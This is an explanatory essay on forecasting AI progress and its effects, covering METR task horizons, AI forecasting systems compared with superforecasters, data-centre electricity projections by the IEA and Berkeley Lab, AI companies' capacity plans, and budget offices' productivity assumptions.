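A trend in measured performance should be easier to forecast than the date of general AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve relating the success rate to the time the tasks take people. The system's task horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

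In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR fitted exponential trends to different periods. The task horizon doubled every 196 days over the full record since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, so a forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends each trend from that point.

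| Doubling time | Mid-March 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 8 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 10 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days | 13 hours | 122 hours |

The slowest trend reaches tasks of almost three working days by the end of 2026, and the fastest reaches about three working weeks. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, above all three trend lines. That month, METR also lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would lower the starting point and put the new result further above the trend. One model's result is weak evidence that the trend has sped up again, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 196 days.

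METR can't currently tell which of the three forecasts for the end of 2026 is right, because all three are above 16 hours, where it considers its measurements unreliable. Its set contains too few tasks that long, so a system that completes nearly every task in the set could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

This also leaves a disagreement about the speed of future AI progress unsettled. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed for two years at some point before 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems were already beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts barely changed their median, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. Such projects are about ten times longer than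 the tasks METR can reliably measure, so it cannot yet reliably test for the condition that brought the two groups' forecasts together.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models are also used to make forecasts. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute started ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset questions" about series such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures, and half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, and the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty so that it can compare them with the superforecasters' 2024 results.

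*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. A linear extrapolation of the models' improvement put parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The expert panel results published in February 2026 gave later dates. The median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

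In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

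In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputed the claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The AI systems have improved since then, but the human score comes from a single round. Good Judgment also argues that many questions are about sport or the weather and have little to do with what governments and companies need to know.

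Another objection is that a system can get a respectable score on ForecastBench by copying market prices instead of forecasting. Forecasters see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, used the market price as a baseline. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been given, and none was clearly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their scores below are on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

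| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Best Cassi system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so copying isn't a reason to dismiss the parity, but most of the score in both cases could have come from the market. The evidence for what the superforecasters themselves added also rests on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have been settled.

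Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving its best forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. The figures below are the scores of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
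| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference between the professionals and the bots was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The summer result is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review written before these two results, projected parity in about June 2027 by extending the trend for simple bots without specialised software.

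On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI system to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Metaculus forecasters had given this a 15% chance in July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it. The article also notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months.

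No one has tested AI systems that make forecasts over several years, because good ones have not existed for long enough. They may also have trouble forecasting AI, as people do. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best of these systems have underestimated AI progress too. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that instructing a system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply.

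## How institutions plan for AI growth, 2023 to 2026

People who build power lines or write national budgets need to know how much electricity data centres will use, how many customers there will be and how much more each worker will produce, so a forecast date for general AI is of little use to them. Electricity use, customer numbers and output per worker all depend on what AI can do, but they grow at very different rates. The forecasting record for data-centre electricity goes back to the 1990s.

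### Data-centre electricity before the AI boom

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, which claimed that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal (reproduced in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). In a longer report, Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998, and he expected the share to grow to half. Berkeley Lab (2001) reports that he expected this within two decades, but a later Berkeley Lab paper reports that he expected it within one.

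Jonathan Koomey led the group at the lab that checked these figures. Mills had assumed that a computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts in use, but measurements showed 135. Corrections like this cut his estimate by a factor of about eight, so his forecast would have been about eight times too high even if he had got the growth rate right. In 2023 data centres used 4.4% of US electricity, and adding the country's computers, phones and networks would still leave the total far below half.

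The *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that US data centres used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2006, more than double the amount in 2000. It projected that they would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, and described a "best practice" scenario in which use fell below its 2006 level.

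The outcome was closer to the second path. US data-centre electricity use grew very little after about 2010 and was about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024). Companies moved their computing from their own server rooms to large cloud facilities, which had better cooling and kept their servers busier.

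The same thing happened worldwide. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) reports that the number of applications running on servers grew more than sixfold from 2010 to 2018, while data centres' energy use rose by only 6%. Other researchers had scaled up old estimates in line with internet traffic or data-centre investment and concluded that energy use might have doubled.

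Sixfold growth in eight years is about 25% a year. For energy use to rise by only 6%, the energy per application must have fallen by about 19% a year. These two trends almost cancelled out, so total energy use looked more stable than it was. If energy per application had fallen by only 10% a year, total use would have grown by about 12% a year and doubled in six years.

In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that electricity use by US data centers would stay flat to 2020 if current trends continued. Use instead reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. AI was only part of the cause. Servers with AI chips went from using less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, but ordinary servers also added almost 30 TWh between 2014 and 2023.

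Several of the same researchers worked on both US projections, each of which extended a trend that was about to end: growth in 2007 and a plateau in 2016. One of them, Masanet, told UC Santa Barbara that projections of computing's energy use won't be accurate beyond a few years, and he and Lei warned in 2020 that demand from AI could grow faster than efficiency.

### The IEA's path to 2030

IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. Its central case reaches about 945 TWh in 2030. The yearly growth factor is

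(945 / 415)^(1/6) = 1.147,

or just under 15% a year. Steady growth at that rate would have given 476 TWh in 2025. The actual figure was 485 TWh, a rise of 17%, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

An error of 2% is encouraging, but the test was easy because the IEA published the projection in April 2025, when companies had already ordered most of that year's equipment. Presenting the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) said that forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and construction sites, while longer ones are much more speculative.

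The IEA's updated projection is 950 TWh in 2030, which requires growth of 14.4% a year from 2025. The table compares it with three simple rules.

| Growth after 2025 | 2027 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, repeating the 2025 increase of 70 TWh | 625 | 835 |
| 12% a year, the average for the five years to 2024 | 608 | 855 |
| 14.4% a year, the IEA's central projection | 635 | 950 |
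| 17% a year, the 2025 rate | 664 | 1,063 |

The IEA has therefore projected exponential growth in data-centre electricity use, slightly slower than the latest rate, instead of the constant annual additions it used to project for solar power. The figures for 2027 will do little to show which of the four rules is most accurate, because the rules differ by only 9% that year and nobody measures data-centre electricity that accurately. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *World Energy Outlook 2024*, gives the IEA's estimate for 2022 as 240 to 340 TWh.

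Differing definitions also make the figures hard to compare. In January 2024, *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) put electricity use at 460 TWh in 2022 and projected just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. Those figures include cryptocurrency but the 485 TWh for 2025 does not, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that demand had hardly grown since 2022.

The IEA's cases for electricity use diverge widely after 2030. Use in 2035 is about 700 TWh if companies adopt AI slowly and shortages delay construction, 970 TWh if efficiency improves quickly, and more than 1,700 TWh if adoption is rapid. The total again depends on two fast, opposing trends. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses, such as generating video, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

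### A higher American projection

Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range the lab had published eighteen months earlier. But it projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, growth of about 22% a year. In 2025, the IEA projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030.

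The two institutions use similar methods, counting servers and multiplying by the power each one draws. Smith and colleagues say the gap between the two forecasts shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about how many chips companies will install. They also tested other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | US data-centre use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 |
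| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 |
| Servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 |
| All low assumptions together, with extra uncertainty | 521 |
| All high assumptions together, with extra uncertainty | 843 |

Market analysts have cut their forecasts of how many AI chips companies will buy in 2030 by as much as half, but raised their forecasts of what companies will spend, because each chip is becoming larger and more expensive.

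If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, the world total in 2030 will be about 1,160 TWh, more than a fifth above the IEA's figure. An earlier IEA forecast, reported by S&P Global (2024), also looks too low for the United States. The agency expected US use to rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026. The 2022 figure was probably too high, since Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 is lower. Even so, steady growth towards the lab's 2028 projection would give about 300 TWh in 2026.

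### Why connection requests overstate demand

Before a data centre can draw power from the grid, its developer has to request a connection. In Texas, requests from large users had reached about 226 gigawatts (GW) by late 2025, and most came from data centres. The state's record demand from all customers is about 85 GW.

Developers have good reasons to request more power than they will use. A company that doesn't know which site will get power first can apply at several, and an extra application costs little compared with a year's delay. Some applicants have land but no customer. Shehabi and colleagues report that Microsoft accused the utility Georgia Power of overestimating demand from projects that hadn't yet chosen it as their supplier.

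Data centres that do open rarely use their full connection capacity. Operators install servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often initially request a larger connection than they need. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, partly because they keep equipment in reserve.

These effects multiply. Suppose developers request 100 GW, a third of that capacity is duplicate requests, half of the rest gets built, and the completed projects use half of their requested capacity on average. Average demand is then 100 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 17 GW. A grid operator must still plan for peaks above that average, but not for anything close to 100 GW. Texas passed a law in 2025 to improve the information about these requests by charging large users at least $100,000 for a connection study and requiring them to disclose duplicate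 requests in the state.

Confusing capacity with consumption can double a forecast even if nothing is counted twice. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, is an average of 74 GW. If connections run at 50% of their capacity on average, supplying 74 GW requires 148 GW of connections. Assuming that those connections ran at full power all year would give a forecast of about 1,300 TWh.

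Some of this overcounting may already be in official forecasts. Smith and colleagues subtracted their own data-centre figures from the latest national forecast by NERC, whose forecasts were far too high in the 1970s. The remainder implies that all other electricity use will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, after many years of almost flat American demand. Factories and electric cars may account for some of that growth, but utilities may also be counting data centres that Berkeley Lab doesn't expect anyone to build. Shehabi and colleagues cite research showing that utilities have consistently overestimated demand.

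### What AI companies planned

AI companies have planned for both too much growth and too little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter.

Growth at an eightyfold yearly rate multiplies demand by 80^(1/4), or about 3, in one quarter, while the planned tenfold rate multiplies it by about 1.8. After three months, demand was therefore about two-thirds higher than planned. It would have reached eight times the plan only if the pace had lasted all year. The three-month gap is still a serious capacity shortage for a company that has to arrange chips and power long in advance.

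OpenAI overestimated how quickly ChatGPT would gain users. Its goal was one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT had 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October, and continued doubling at that pace would have taken it to one billion by about the end of the year. Linear growth would have reached one billion in February 2026. ChatGPT was still approaching one billion about seven months after OpenAI's target date, so the linear projection was also too optimistic.

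Companies have mostly raised their plans for capital spending, much of it on data centres. The table compares their first published plans with later figures.

| Company | Year | First plan | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $75bn | $91bn spent |
| Amazon | 2025 | about $100bn | about $131bn spent |
| Meta | 2025 | $60–65bn | $72bn spent |
| Alphabet | 2026 | $175–185bn | $195–205bn planned |
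| Amazon | 2026 | about $200bn | about $220bn planned |

A company controls its own budget, so these revisions show changes of mind more than forecasting errors. They also partly reflect higher prices. The IEA reports a shortage of the memory used in AI chips and expects it to last through at least 2027.

The IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion in 2025. Five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides. Yet the agency barely changed its electricity projection for 2030, because chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are in short supply. In the 2010s, energy forecasters who scaled up their estimates with investment were badly wrong, and the same method would be risky now. The spending could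 also fall, because the companies can no longer pay for all of it from their own funds and depend partly on investors' willingness to lend.

### What budget offices assume

Official economic forecasts give AI a much smaller role. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, leaving productivity about 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be. In November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility assumed that AI would add about 0.2 points a year by the end of its five-year forecast, but it lowered its forecast for overall productivity growth.

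Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out the reasoning behind low estimates most explicitly in 2024. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

The first number is small because he estimated that AI could perform about 20% of tasks but would be profitable to use for less than a quarter of those. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used a similar approach with higher estimates of exposure, adoption and savings. They estimated that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in the United States, roughly four to nine times his figure. Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling both the share of activity and the saving quadruples the result.

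These estimates depend heavily on what AI could do at the time. A system that can handle week-long projects affects more tasks than one that drafts emails, so an estimate can be out of date within a couple of years even if its arithmetic is sound. But greater capability doesn't raise productivity until firms reorganise their work around it, and that can take much longer.

A central assumption also leaves out unlikely but large effects. If there were a 10% chance that AI would add two percentage points to annual growth, that chance alone would raise expected growth by 0.2 points, twice the Congressional Budget Office's figure. But a government that spent the extra tax revenue in advance would be short of money nine times out of ten. A cautious central figure is therefore sensible for setting budgets but a poor guide to how much a government should prepare for rapid change.

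### Scenarios without probabilities

Other public bodies describe several possible outcomes instead of giving a single number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as plausible. The OECD describes four scenarios for the same period, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

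These ranges reflect the uncertainty better than a single forecast, and a ministry can use them to check whether a policy would work in each scenario. But without probabilities, it can't use them to decide which scenario to spend the most on preparing for, and almost any outcome in 2030 will match one of them.

Berkeley Lab doesn't attach probabilities to its range either, but its scenarios are easier to learn from because each one changes a stated quantity, such as how long a chip lasts. If US data centres use 800 TWh in 2030, researchers can check whether companies bought more chips than expected or used them more heavily, and correct the assumption that was wrong.

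### Firms adopt AI more slowly than it improves

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change in the question's wording, according to figures published in the summer of 2026. METR's task horizon for leading AI systems rose from about 5 hours to at least 16 hours in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026.

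The table extends the Census figures in three ways. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100%.

| Share of firms using AI | Latest | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 22% | 34% | 46% |
| S-curve | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Exponential | 22% | 40% | 73% |

The straight-line forecast would be adequate for an agency planning two years of training courses for firms new to AI. It is only three percentage points below the S-curve forecast, and the agency can revise its plan as new survey results arrive.

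The same straight line would be a bad basis for planning computing capacity. The survey counts a firm that used a chatbot once the same as one that runs thousands of AI agents all day, so use can multiply while the number of users barely changes. The IEA reports that over the past year the major AI providers' active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold, while electricity use rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres and by 17% in data centres as a whole. A power company would build far too much if it planned for fivefold growth, and a 17% increase in capacity would last an AI company only weeks.
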